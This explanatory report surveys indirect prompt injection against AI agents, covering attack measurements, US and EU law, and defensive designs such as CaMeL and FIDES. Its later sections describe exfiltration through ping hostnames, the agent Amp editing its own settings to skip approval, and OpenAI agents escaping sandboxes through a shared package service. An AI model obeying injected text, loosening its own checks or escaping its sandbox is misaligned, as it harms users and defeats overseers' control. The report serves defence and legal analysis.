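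Google's search covers public pages whose text matches a known pattern. It leaves out social media, which Google is studying separately, and it can't include emails or private documents, so it would have missed EchoLeak. A page in the archive is also evidence only of an attempted attack, since an AI agent may never have read it.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) measured how often models comply with injected text on the web. Smaller models complied in up to 8% of cases when they received a page as plain text, and less often when its structure was intact. That rate is enough to matter if many agents read a page, but estimating the harm also requires knowing how many do and what they have permission to do.

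Two security vendors have published cases from live websites. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, used *telemetry*, the data that security products collect as they run. Its March 3, 2026 report describes 22 techniques for building hostile prompts, according to VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* (2026). The report also includes what Unit 42 calls its first observed case of someone using hidden text to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* covers ten verified examples, with aims such as financial fraud, destroying data and stealing API keys.

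Both companies sell security products, so they benefit if customers worry about these attacks. Their examples still prove that people are attempting such attacks outside laboratories, but counts of 22 techniques and ten examples don't measure how common the attacks are. Forcepoint also found its examples by searching for phrases that commonly open a prompt injection, and a search like that finds the crudest attacks. It would probably miss many of the attacks that worked best in Nasr and colleagues' tests, because they read like ordinary office procedure.

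### Counting break-ins and attempts

A *honeypot* is a decoy computer that researchers put online to see who attacks it. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes one built to imitate Ollama, a popular program for running AI models on one's own machines. Ollama doesn't ask for a password by default. Over about a year, another research team counted more than 152,000 Ollama servers open to the internet.

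Four of these decoys ran for 84 days, until September 20, 2026, and received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. About 79% of the requests were only for basic information, such as which models were available. Another 3,983 were attempts to change the models on the server, mostly by downloading new ones. Some visitors tried to read stored passwords or run software that mines cryptocurrency.

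The total is a poor measure of the number of attackers, since a single address sent more than 63,000 requests. Some visitors were probably harmless, because researchers and search engines also scan the internet for open servers. Asking a server for its version number is hardly an attack, unlike trying to read its password file.

A few visitors combined the two routes in the same order as the Amazon Q attacker. One tried to create a model with a built-in instruction to send users' data to an outside address. Others tried to plant a prompt asking for a donation in Bitcoin.

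Elzer and colleagues saw no indirect prompt injection, as would be expected, since their decoy had no model behind it and didn't read emails or web pages. Google's search has the opposite limitation because a web archive contains hostile pages but no record of stolen passwords.

General breach statistics cover stolen passwords much better. In Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report*, misuse of credentials was the most common way in, at about 22% of breaches. The report counts confirmed breaches, not attempts, but it covers all kinds of computer systems, and few of the victims would have been running AI agents. Credential misuse naturally ranks high in such a count because it is an old and widespread method.

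IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* surveyed 600 organizations that had suffered a breach. Of these, 13% reported a breach involving an AI model or application, and 97% of that group said they lacked proper access controls for AI. The survey doesn't establish that missing access controls caused nearly all of these breaches. The 97% figure would be weak evidence of that if most other companies lacked the same controls. Some of the breaches may also have involved hostile input, which can succeed even when access controls work correctly.

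### Why the totals can't be compared

These sources can't be used to compare how much harm the two routes cause, because they measured different things. Google counted web pages, Elzer and colleagues counted requests to a decoy, and Verizon and IBM counted breaches or the organizations that reported them.

Mixed attacks can also be counted twice when figures from different sources are added together, because the same incident can fit either category. The AI Incident Database describes the attack on Cline as a prompt injection exploit, while a breach survey could reasonably record it as a stolen credential.

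Figures for losses are even more limited. Brodt and colleagues describe the theft of $47,000 from an AI agent named Freysa in November 2024 as the first real financial loss from promptware, but the money was the prize in a public game that invited people to talk the agent into handing it over. They also cite the theft of about 55 ether, a cryptocurrency, from the AI trading agent AIXBT in March 2025. A news headline in their reference list attributes that loss, worth about $100,000, to a hacker who got unauthorized access to the agent's dashboard. If the headline is right, the attacker broke in before giving the agent any orders, and the loss resulted at least partly from intrusion.

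A fair comparison would need companies that recorded every incident in the same way, including the first unauthorized step and the money lost. Analysts would still have to decide how to divide the cost between the two kinds of attack in a case like Cline's, where a bot apparently let the attacker in but the malicious release went out because the company had deleted the wrong key.

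## Whether tricking an AI system is unauthorized access in law

A company can clean up after a mixed attack without classifying it, but a court often has to decide whether the attack involved unauthorized access. Under US hacking law, whether someone committed a crime can depend on whether they had permission to access a computer.

The main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in the 1980s with computer break-ins in mind. Calo and colleagues repeat the popular story that the law came about because President Reagan watched *War Games*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war.

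### Access and damage

Three offences matter most for AI systems. As the U.S. Code defines them, a person commits an offence by:

- intentionally accessing a computer *without authorization* and obtaining information from it
- *exceeding authorized access*, which means having permission to use a computer but using it to obtain or alter information they are "not entitled so to obtain or alter"
- knowingly causing the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally causing *damage without authorization*.

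Courts treat practically any internet-connected computer as protected by the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) explain in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*. Attempting to violate the Act is also a crime. Victims can sue if they lost at least $5,000 in a year or suffered certain other harms, but can't use the Act to sue a company for designing its software negligently.

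Under the Act, damage means harm to the "integrity or availability" of a computer system or its programs and data, but not to confidentiality. Someone who copies a secret file without changing anything hasn't obviously caused damage, so a prosecutor would probably have to rely on one of the two access offences.

The damage offence doesn't require access. The words "without authorization" apply to the damage, so the offence depends on whether the victim agreed to the effect, not on whether the attacker was allowed to access the system. Of the three offences, this one could most easily cover an attack through permitted inputs.

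### Gates up or down

For years, federal appeals courts disagreed about what it means to exceed authorized access. Siva Kumar and colleagues counted four courts that convicted people for using their access for an improper purpose, such as one prohibited by an employer's policy, and three that required getting around a barrier.

The Supreme Court settled most of this question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren was a police officer who had access to a police database for his work. He was caught in an FBI sting looking up a record for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded authorized access, because he was entitled to access the database and his reason for using it didn't matter.

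The Court called its test a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry. A person either can or can't get into a computer, and the same is true of any particular part of it, such as a file, folder or database. Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work the Court cited, explained in the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* that a person breaks the law by bypassing "a gate that is down".

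The Court declined to decide whether a gate must be a technical barrier, such as a password screen, or could also be a line in a contract. The digital-rights group EFF found this odd, since most of the opinion pointed towards technical barriers. It also reported Kerr's suggestion that the Court may have had to leave the question open to keep six justices together. As a result, a company can still argue that its terms of service are a gate, though the argument is weaker than it was before 2021.

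Like the access matrix, the test covers whether a person may open an object, but not why they opened it or what they did with the contents.

### Five tricks, argued both ways

Three years before *Van Buren*, Calo and colleagues made up five cases in which someone tricks a machine-learning system, and argued both sides of each.

| Trick | Why the Act might apply | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| An abusive man hides a sound in a television advertisement, and his ex's voice assistant publishes her location | He transmitted a command, and it could lead to violence | Voice is how people are supposed to control the assistant, and he got around no protection |
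| The founder of a driverless-car company alters stop signs near a rival's plant, and someone is hurt in a crash | He sent false information to the rival's cars | Changing the scenery a camera may pass is hardly a "transmission" |
| A shoplifter wears makeup that makes a store's face recognition take her for someone else | She also sent false information to a computer | She may put what she likes on her own face |
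| Teenagers rate thousands of skateboarding pictures as "risk averse", and one of them gets a loan from the lender whose model they corrupted | They planted a false pattern in the model | They used the lender's rating system as the lender had set it up |
| An employee questions a drug-dosing model until he can reconstruct the patient data behind it | The company never meant to release the data | He was allowed to use the model, and only asked it questions |

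Precedents supported both sides. In *United States v. Mitra*, the court counted a radio signal that jammed police communications as a transmission under the Act, which helps the case against the founder. The teenagers would cite *United States v. Kane*, in which a gambler found a sequence of buttons that made a poker machine declare him the winner. The court refused to apply the Act because he hadn't circumvented any security.

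Calo and colleagues worried most about how similar the stop sign and makeup cases are. Most people want the law to punish the founder, and many think that hiding from face recognition is a reasonable way to protect privacy. But a court that convicts the founder for feeding false information to a camera would have trouble explaining why makeup is different. The amount of harm doesn't distinguish the two cases, since an altered sign may cause no accident and makeup may help a thief. The rule on attempts adds to the difficulty, because someone who defaces a sign might be attempting to attack every car that passes, including those with a human driver.

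*Van Buren* makes the employee harder to convict, because he was allowed to access the model and his purpose no longer matters. The ruling has much less effect on the cases of the sign and the hidden sound, which rest mainly on the damage offence. The Supreme Court wasn't interpreting that offence, so those cases are about as uncertain as they were in 2018. Wrecking a car's computer in a crash would certainly count as damage, but the prosecutor would have to prove that the founder intended that damage.

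### Eight attacks by a paying customer

Siva Kumar and colleagues asked whether each of eight attacks on an imagined image-recognition service would break the law. Customers send the service pictures and get back labels, under terms of service based on Google's. The attacker is a genuine customer with no inside knowledge of the model. Their "broad" reading of the law counts access for an improper purpose as unauthorized, and their "narrow" reading requires the attacker to bypass a technical barrier.

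| Attack | Access offence, narrow reading | Access offence, broad reading | Damage offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | No | No | No |
| Recovering private features of the training data | No | Possible | No |
| Finding out whether a record was in the training data | No | Possible | No |
| Copying the model by asking it questions | No | Possible | No |
| Making the model do a job it wasn't built for | No | Yes | Yes |
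| Poisoning | No | Possible | Yes |
| Tampering with a model while people download it | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Exploiting a bug in the software underneath the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

They predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrow reading, and it largely did. Under that reading, only two of the attacks are access offences, and both involve conventional hacking. The other six use queries or feedback that the service accepts from its customers. So for this imaginary service, the legal line falls in nearly the same place as the line between intrusions and attacks through permitted inputs. The narrow reading also suggests that distilling a model through an honestly opened account is a matter for contract law, though the analysis doesn't cover accounts opened under false names.

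The damage column is less convincing. It doesn't count an evasion attack as damage because the service only gives a wrong answer and nothing in it is corrupted or deleted. It does count making the model do another job, on the ground that this impairs the system's integrity. For example, an attacker might get a photo-storage service to solve the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. But neither attack changes the model's parameters. Both should count as damage if integrity covers how a system behaves, and neither should if it covers only what the system stores. Poisoning is easier to call damage because it changes the model itself.

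Siva Kumar and colleagues welcomed the narrow reading because companies that can't rely on their terms of service to deter people have more reason to build real protections. They argued that the terms don't stop criminals, who don't read them, but may keep honest security researchers from running useful tests. A company that suffers a loss can still sue for breach of contract. Calo and colleagues also worried about discouraging research, but they thought that if tricking a model isn't hacking, a company might think it has no duty to protect against it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already pursues companies whose poor security exposes people's data. They suggested that the FTC could treat weakness against known tricks as an unfair practice without deciding whether tricking is hacking.

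### Whether a prompt can get past a gate

Neither of these papers deals with prompt injection, which became a practical problem later. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that some of it is unauthorized access:

1. Under *Van Buren*, a person who gets past a restriction in a computer's code lacks authorization.
2. Developers restrict what their models will produce.
3. A user who writes a prompt to defeat that restriction has intentionally got past it.
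4. The model's answer is information, even if it didn't exist until the user asked.

In a longer article, *Hacking Generative AI* (2025), Kilovaty classifies the offence as exceeding authorized access and proposes that prosecutors pursue only serious cases, because so many people try to persuade chatbots to do things they are meant to refuse.

The second step is the weak one. Kilovaty calls the restrictions "hard-coded", but a model's refusals are mostly tendencies learned in training. Kerr distinguishes a real barrier from a mere "speed bump", and Kilovaty admits that it is hard to say which a refusal is. It is also hard to identify a closed area that the user has entered. The closed areas in *Van Buren* were things like files and databases, but a model uses the same parameters to explain how to make a bomb as it does to explain how to make bread. The argument works better if the user gets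 a chatbot to fetch another customer's records, because those are stored somewhere closed to the user.

All of this concerns people typing to a model. Khanna's *Ignore Prior Instructions* concludes that an attacker using indirect injection passes through no gate, because they write only in their own web page or email and the agent opens the user's files with the user's credentials. On a strict reading of *Van Buren*, nobody has exceeded their access. Khanna sees this as a gap that Congress should close by extending the offence to anyone who makes an authorized system act outside its user's aims.

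Kilovaty and Khanna both discuss SQL injection, where a visitor types database commands into a website's search box. Kerr considers this "unauthorized and illegal" even though anyone may use the box. The comparison defeats the simplest form of Khanna's argument, because it shows that permission to enter text is no defence if the text gives access to something restricted. The outsider who emails the office assistant has the same sort of permission as the visitor, and also gets records they couldn't otherwise open.

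But a defence lawyer would certainly distinguish this from SQL injection, where the attacker sends a request and the database answers it. Here, the outsider sends an email and waits for somebody else's agent to read it, open a file and email the file out. This looks more like persuading an employee to send the file, which may be fraud but doesn't normally make the persuader the one who accessed the computer. So the result depends on whether a court thinks an agent is more like a database or an employee. Technically it resembles both, since it carries out text mechanically but also has to choose among requests.

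### Damage without entry

The damage offence avoids the argument over gates. An email is surely information, so Khanna's doubt that plain English counts as a "program, information, code, or command" seems minor. The doubt about causation is more serious. A prosecutor would have to show that the attacker knowingly caused a transmission to a protected computer, even though the attacker only posted text that an agent later found, and the agent made its own choices.

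*Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011) is a closer match for attacks through permitted inputs than any of the AI hypotheticals. A union flooded a building company with phone calls and emails until its staff could hardly use their own systems. The appeals court rejected the claim of unauthorized access because the company let the public call and write to it. It allowed the damage claim to go ahead because the messages had reduced the company's ability to use its systems and data. The company had let the union contact it, but hadn't agreed to that disruption.

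Following *Pulte*, a hostile email that gets an assistant to delete its user's files could well be a crime, since deletion impairs the files' availability. An email that gets the same assistant to send a confidential contract to a stranger is harder to prosecute under this part of the Act, because the contract is still available and unaltered. The prosecutor would have to argue that the email impaired the assistant's integrity, in a broad sense of the word that is common in writing on AI but that courts haven't clearly adopted. Congress wrote the damage offence for vandalism and left theft to the access offences.

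### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important ruling so far on AI agents under the CFAA involved no hostile input. The AI company Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. Amazon had said before Comet came out that it didn't want the Assistant in its store. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Perplexity chose not to send a *user-agent string*, a label that would have let Amazon recognize the Assistant and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025.

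*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Comet works, which mattered a great deal. The browser runs on the user's computer. When the user asks for something, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon.

In March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems while the case continued. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision against a company that kept operating on Facebook for its users after Facebook had told it to stop. On this view, the customers' consent did not authorize the agent's access once Amazon had refused it, even though the agent used the customers'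 own accounts.

On August 4, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order, finding that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers. It didn't decide whether Amazon's refusal had withdrawn authorization. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges took "whoever" to mean a person. They reasoned that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the user had accessed Amazon. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but in the judges' view that alone didn't amount to entering Amazon's servers.

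*Power Ventures* was the obvious obstacle, but the judges pointed out that the earlier court had mostly discussed authorization rather than access. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) adds that the court had simply assumed there was access. The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were guilty of hacking, its customers might be guilty of helping it, and the judges doubted that Congress wanted to make criminals of people who shop with a browser.

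The ruling is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They decided only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, and noted that Amazon can still set rules for its customers in its terms of service. Ropes & Gray warn that a different design could lead to a different result, for example an agent that runs on its developer's servers and contacts websites from there, as many agents do.

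On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court turned down Amazon's latest request on September 10, which left the August ruling in place.

### A hijacked agent with its user's credentials

The judges had no reason to consider hijacked agents, so applying their reasoning to one is an inference. Suppose an outsider's email takes over an office's AI assistant while it is signed in as an employee, and the assistant sends the outsider a confidential contract. To convict someone of unauthorized access, a court has to identify a person who accessed the file.

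If an agent is a tool, the assistant can't have committed the offence. The law firm ZwillGen reads the ruling to mean that an AI agent can't "intentionally access" a computer. The assistant used the employee's account, but the employee was allowed to open the contract and never intended to send it to a stranger. That leaves the outsider, whose position is similar to Perplexity's. Both sent instructions to software on somebody else's computer and got information back without connecting directly to the system that held it. If sending instructions isn't access, the outsider may not have accessed anything either, in which case nobody committed the offence.

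A court could reach the opposite result from the same opinion. In that opinion, the user was the one accessing Amazon because the Assistant was carrying out the user's wishes. A hijacked assistant is carrying out the outsider's wishes, so perhaps it has become the outsider's tool. According to a news report on Stockopedia, one judge suggested at the June hearing that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", but nobody gave the outsider a key. The concern about turning ordinary shoppers into criminals also doesn't apply to the outsider, though the rule of lenity protects unsympathetic defendants too.

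This second reading seems more sensible because it is based on whose purpose the tool served, which distinguishes a hijacking from ordinary use. But it stretches the word "access", and a cautious prosecutor might prefer a charge that doesn't depend on that word, such as wire fraud. California's hacking law may also be easier to apply, because it covers anyone who knowingly and without permission "causes" access as well as anyone who gains it. Amazon's claim under that law failed because the judges thought the user had caused the access, but in a hijacking the outsider is the obvious cause.

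### Insurance for false data

Insurers have been arguing about the same distinction for longer, because many policies cover computer fraud without saying whether giving a computer false information counts.

Universal American, a health insurer, let medical providers enter claims directly into its computer system. It paid out more than $18 million for services that nobody had provided. Its own insurance covered losses from a "fraudulent entry" of data into the system, and the company argued that the false claims qualified. In 2015, New York's highest court held that the phrase covered unauthorized access to the system, such as by hackers, but not false content submitted by authorized users.

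In a partly similar case in 2018, a federal appeals court in New York ruled for Medidata, a software company, against its insurer. A fraudster had sent Medidata staff emails that seemed to come from the company's president, and an employee wired the fraudster almost $4.8 million. Medidata accepted that nobody had hacked it. But the fraudster had used code that made Medidata's email system display a false sender, and the court treated this as a fraudulent entry of data that manipulated the system.

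In both cases, the company lost money because of a message that arrived by an open route. Universal American's computer correctly processed false information, while the message to Medidata made its computer misidentify the sender. If an AI assistant pays a false invoice, the loss seems to belong with Universal American's. An email that gives the assistant orders is harder to classify because it manipulates the software, as in *Medidata*, but needs no forged sender and enters no code in the usual sense. The *Medidata* decision was also a short order that doesn't bind later courts. A company that wants insurance for both kinds of loss would do better to get policy wording that names them than to rely on either case.

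### "Unauthorised third parties" in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to make them resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It lists attacks that developers should guard against where appropriate, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err.

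Someone who poisons a dataset by buying an expired domain on its list is authorized to publish on that domain. If "unauthorised" described a person's access, Article 15 would cover poisoning but exclude one of the cheapest ways to do it. The word makes more sense as a description of the attack's effect, because the domain's buyer is allowed to publish pictures there but has no authority to change how someone else's model behaves. An introductory passage of the Act supports this reading, since it describes the same attackers as "malicious" third parties. The wording is still unfortunate, because a developer could argue that a customer or registered user isn't an unauthorised party.

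Most office assistants probably aren't high-risk systems, so Article 15 wouldn't apply to them. For those that are, the Act as adopted in 2024 set a starting date of August 2, 2026, or a year later for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

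## Defences that assume the input is hostile

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems resist hostile input, but the usual filters and training still let some attacks through. Other defences assume that hostile text will reach the model and that the model may obey it, so they limit the harm the model can do if it does.

### Rules about combining powers

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one agent three things at once:

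- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for an attacker's text or images to reach the model
- a way to communicate with the outside that an attacker could use to steal the data.

If an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally, an attacker can easily trick it into looking up private data and sending it out. Simon Willison advises people who connect tools from different suppliers to avoid this combination entirely. He has little faith in products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security that is "very much a failing grade".

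Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or through another reliable check. The rule covers damage as well as theft, because "changing state" includes deleting a file or making a payment. Willison's trifecta covers only stolen data, so it doesn't include an email that gets an agent to delete its user's files.

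The office assistant reads mail from strangers, opens confidential files and sends messages, so it has all three properties under either rule. The table adapts the remedies Meta suggests for a similar hypothetical agent called Email-Bot.

| Property removed | Change to the office assistant | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads mail only from approved senders | Replies to new customers |
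| B | It can't open the employee's files or private mail | Answers to questions about a contract |
| C | It drafts replies, and the employee approves each one | Replies while nobody is watching |

Only the first change concerns input. The other two reduce the assistant's access and authority, so they would also limit an intruder who took control of it with a stolen password. The first also depends on keeping intruders out of approved senders' accounts, since a hostile message from a supplier's stolen mailbox would come from an approved address.

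It can be hard to tell whether an agent has a given property, such as the ability to send data out. In EchoLeak, the web address of an image could carry data out of Copilot, so the attack didn't need a tool for sending mail. Willison points out that any tool that can request a web page, load an image or offer a link for the user to click can also send data out.

Meta's limit applies to a session, so an agent may do research on the open web and then open internal files, provided the software cuts off its outside communication in between. Starting a new session clears the context window, but the agent still has property A (processing untrusted input) if it reads long-term memories that hostile text may have reached.

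### Planning before reading

A developer whose agent needs all three properties can keep them in separate parts of the system. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger a harmful action.

| Design | How it works | What hostile content can still do |
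|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | Change the details of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
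| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without tools | Falsify what the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls tools and reading models | The same |
| Context minimization | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, such as a database search |

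CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, follows the fifth design, and later researchers often compare their own defences with it. Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to send a client, Ms. Lee, the contract she requested in her latest email. CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows:

1. A planning model sees the employee's request and the list of tools, but not the email. It writes a short program to fetch Ms. Lee's latest email, find the name of the contract in it, open that file and send it to her address in the company's contact list.
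2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time and fetches the email.
3. A second model reads the email and returns the name of the contract. This model can't call any tools.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from. The contract's name came from an outside email, the file from the company's storage and the address from its contact list.
5. Before sending the file, the interpreter checks these records against a policy, for example a rule that Ms. Lee may receive only her own contracts.

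If the email contains an instruction to forward other files to a stranger, the planning model never receives it and the reading model has no tools to carry it out. But the email could still cause the reading model to return the name of another client's contract, and then only the policy check in step 5 prevents a leak.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a case of this kind. In a version without records of origin, an injected reading model copies private notes into a reply, and the planned program sends it. The paper also includes another example of Denning's implicit flow, in which a program sends a 1 or a 0 depending on the reading model's answer. The recipient learns something about the answer, but the message contains only a constant, so checking where its contents came from would not detect the leak.

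### Hiding only the untrusted parts

CaMeL's planning model writes its program without seeing what any tool returns. Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, hides fewer tool results from its planning model. Its software labels each result with how far to trust it and who may read it. If a result is less trusted or more secret than the conversation so far, the software stores it and gives the model only a name for it. The model sees all other results in full and can adjust its plan in response.

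This avoids the main drawback of the low-water-mark rule. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The planning model gets a name that stands for the emails, passes it to an isolated model that writes the summary, and gets back a second name that stands for the summary. It then uses the second name to send the summary to the colleague. The planning model hasn't read any outside text, so it keeps its privileges.

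When the planning model needs information from a text that is hidden from it, the isolated model can answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer limits an attacker's influence to one bit, but the attacker can still do harm if the question is whether to pay a false invoice.

FIDES enforces two policies. Under the first, an action with consequences may go ahead only if trusted information determined it, although a developer can relax this for the text of a message. Under the second, information may go only to people who are allowed to read all of it. If *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the permitted readers of two documents, and *R* is the set of people who will receive an email based on both, the software requires

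*R* ⊆ *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara may read a contract, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read a price list. An email that draws on both may then go only to Ben and Cara.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Without the policy checks, some attacks succeeded, so hiding text isn't enough on its own. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Like CaMeL, it doesn't stop every implicit flow, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls may be able to infer something about the hidden data.

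### Three designs from late 2026

Hempel and colleagues designed KAIROS for cases where a security check comes too early to detect the harm, such as a setup script whose theft of a private key becomes apparent only when it runs. KAIROS runs the agent inside a virtual machine and monitors the files and network traffic that cross the machine's boundary. The monitor can allow, refuse or defer an action. It puts deferred file changes in a separate copy that only the agent sees, so the agent can keep working. When the script later runs and tries to send out the key, the monitor refuses the request. A second language model then reviews the evidence and discards the script before it reaches the user's real files.

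*APEX* (2026) turns the user's request into a contract before the agent reads anything from outside. The contract lists the permitted actions and where each detail, such as an account number, may come from. APEX also replaces pieces of untrusted text with random decoy markers. If a marker appears as the recipient of an email, the agent must have taken the recipient from text that was not an authorized source for it.

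*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) is the strictest of the three. No model writes the policy. Before the agent reads any outside text, the planning model commits to every action that changes something, and fixed code allows an action only if the user's request states its recipient, amount or destination exactly. If an address appears only in an email, the software has to ask the user. Hostile text therefore can't add an action, or redirect one to a recipient the user hasn't named or confirmed, whatever the model does.

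*Twin Agent* (2026) relaxes the separation instead. One agent explores untrusted material and passes short hints to a second agent, which has the privileges. A developer can trade usefulness for security by changing how much the hints may contain, but the design has no formal guarantee.

### Results on AgentDojo

CaMeL has been a baseline in tests of all three newer designs. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed when not under attack.

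| Agent's model | Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None | 17.0% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | CaMeL | 1.1% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | APEX | 0% | 86.6% |
| Average of 15 mostly small models | None | 16.7% | 59.4% |
| Average of 15 mostly small models | CaMeL | 0.1% | 24.9% |
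| Average of 15 mostly small models | CapLite | 0% | 28.1% |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack in all three tests, but its effect on ordinary work varied enormously, partly because the planning model has to write a program that runs. With one small model, Xu and colleagues found that CaMeL had no working program in 68% of cases. Those failures account for some of the security in that test, because a program that never runs can't be hijacked. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, still completed less than half as many tasks with CaMeL as without it, probably in part because Hempel and colleagues ran every defence without a person to approve blocked actions.

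CaMeL also used far more tokens per task in the test of 15 models (93,700) than an undefended agent (28,000) or CapLite (17,100). Hempel and colleagues quote CaMeL's own figures of about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an ordinary agent.

The newer defences all did better than CaMeL on ordinary tasks, but each one's own designers ran the comparison. Most of these results also come from fixed attacks. When an attacker rewrote each injection over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded against KAIROS and 52.4% against an undefended agent. KAIROS's second model has to read untrusted text to judge a deferred action, so an attacker can try to manipulate it. No attacks succeeded against APEX in three adaptive tests, but it also relies on a model for some judgments. CapLite's limits on recipients and destinations don't depend on a model's judgment, which is a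 stronger reason to trust it than any number of failed attacks. However, it completed less than half as many tasks as an undefended agent.

A guarantee also holds only under its assumptions. CaMeL keeps hostile data away from the planning model, but that model has to read the list of tools. *APEX* reports that 13.8% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL on another benchmark, where that list includes the attacker's own tools alongside legitimate ones.

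### The model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from institutions including Google, Nvidia and several US universities, makes the general case for such designs. An operating system doesn't assume that the programs it runs are well behaved, and the paper proposes treating an agent's model the same way. A *reference monitor*, a component outside the model, checks every action against a policy before it happens. It blocks a forbidden action whether the cause was a hostile email, a hidden backdoor or an honest mistake.

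As evidence, the paper reviews eleven real attacks on agents and identifies the security principles each one violated. Its summary table and case descriptions differ on three attacks, so both counts appear here.

| Principle | Meaning | Attacks, by the summary | Attacks, by the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Sensitive information doesn't leak to untrusted places | 11 | 11 |
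| Least privilege | Each part has only the permissions its task requires | 6 | 7 |
| Complete mediation | The monitor checks every request | 3 | 4 |
| Tamper resistance | Attackers can't alter the parts that enforce security | 2 | 3 |
| Allowance for human error | The design expects people to misread prompts or make mistakes | 2 | 1 |

In one of the eleven cases, a prompt hidden in a code file got the coding agent Claude Code to read secret keys. The agent needed a person's approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for "ping", which tests whether another machine is reachable. The computer first looks up that machine's name, and the attacker's prompt put the stolen data into the name. In another case, the agent Amp edited its own settings file so that it could run additional commands without approval. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) studies a similar weakness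 in the code editor VS Code. Since version 1.104, VS Code's agent has had to ask the user before editing the workspace's settings files.

The eleven cases show that real attacks exploited missing controls that security engineers have understood for decades, but they can't show how often each failure occurs. Ten of the eleven come from one researcher's blog, Embrace the Red, which is also an affiliation of one of the paper's authors. All eleven attacks worked, so the sample includes no agents whose controls stopped an attack. All eleven also violated the information flow principle, but this is partly a result of how they were selected. Most were chosen from a literature about stealing data, and any data theft violates that principle.

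No one rebuilt these eleven agents with the missing controls and attacked them again, and for several cases the paper describes the necessary defence as an open problem. Its claim that these principles would prevent a large share of attacks is therefore a reasonable but untested prediction.

Skeptics object that a capable enough model will break out of whatever confines it. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes but shared a service for downloading software packages, which they used to exchange messages and reach the open internet. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the sandboxes violated the principles, because the shared service gave the agents a route that nobody was checking. This explains the failure, but an engineer could explain almost any escape that way afterwards. It doesn't show whether anyone can find all such routes before a model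 does.

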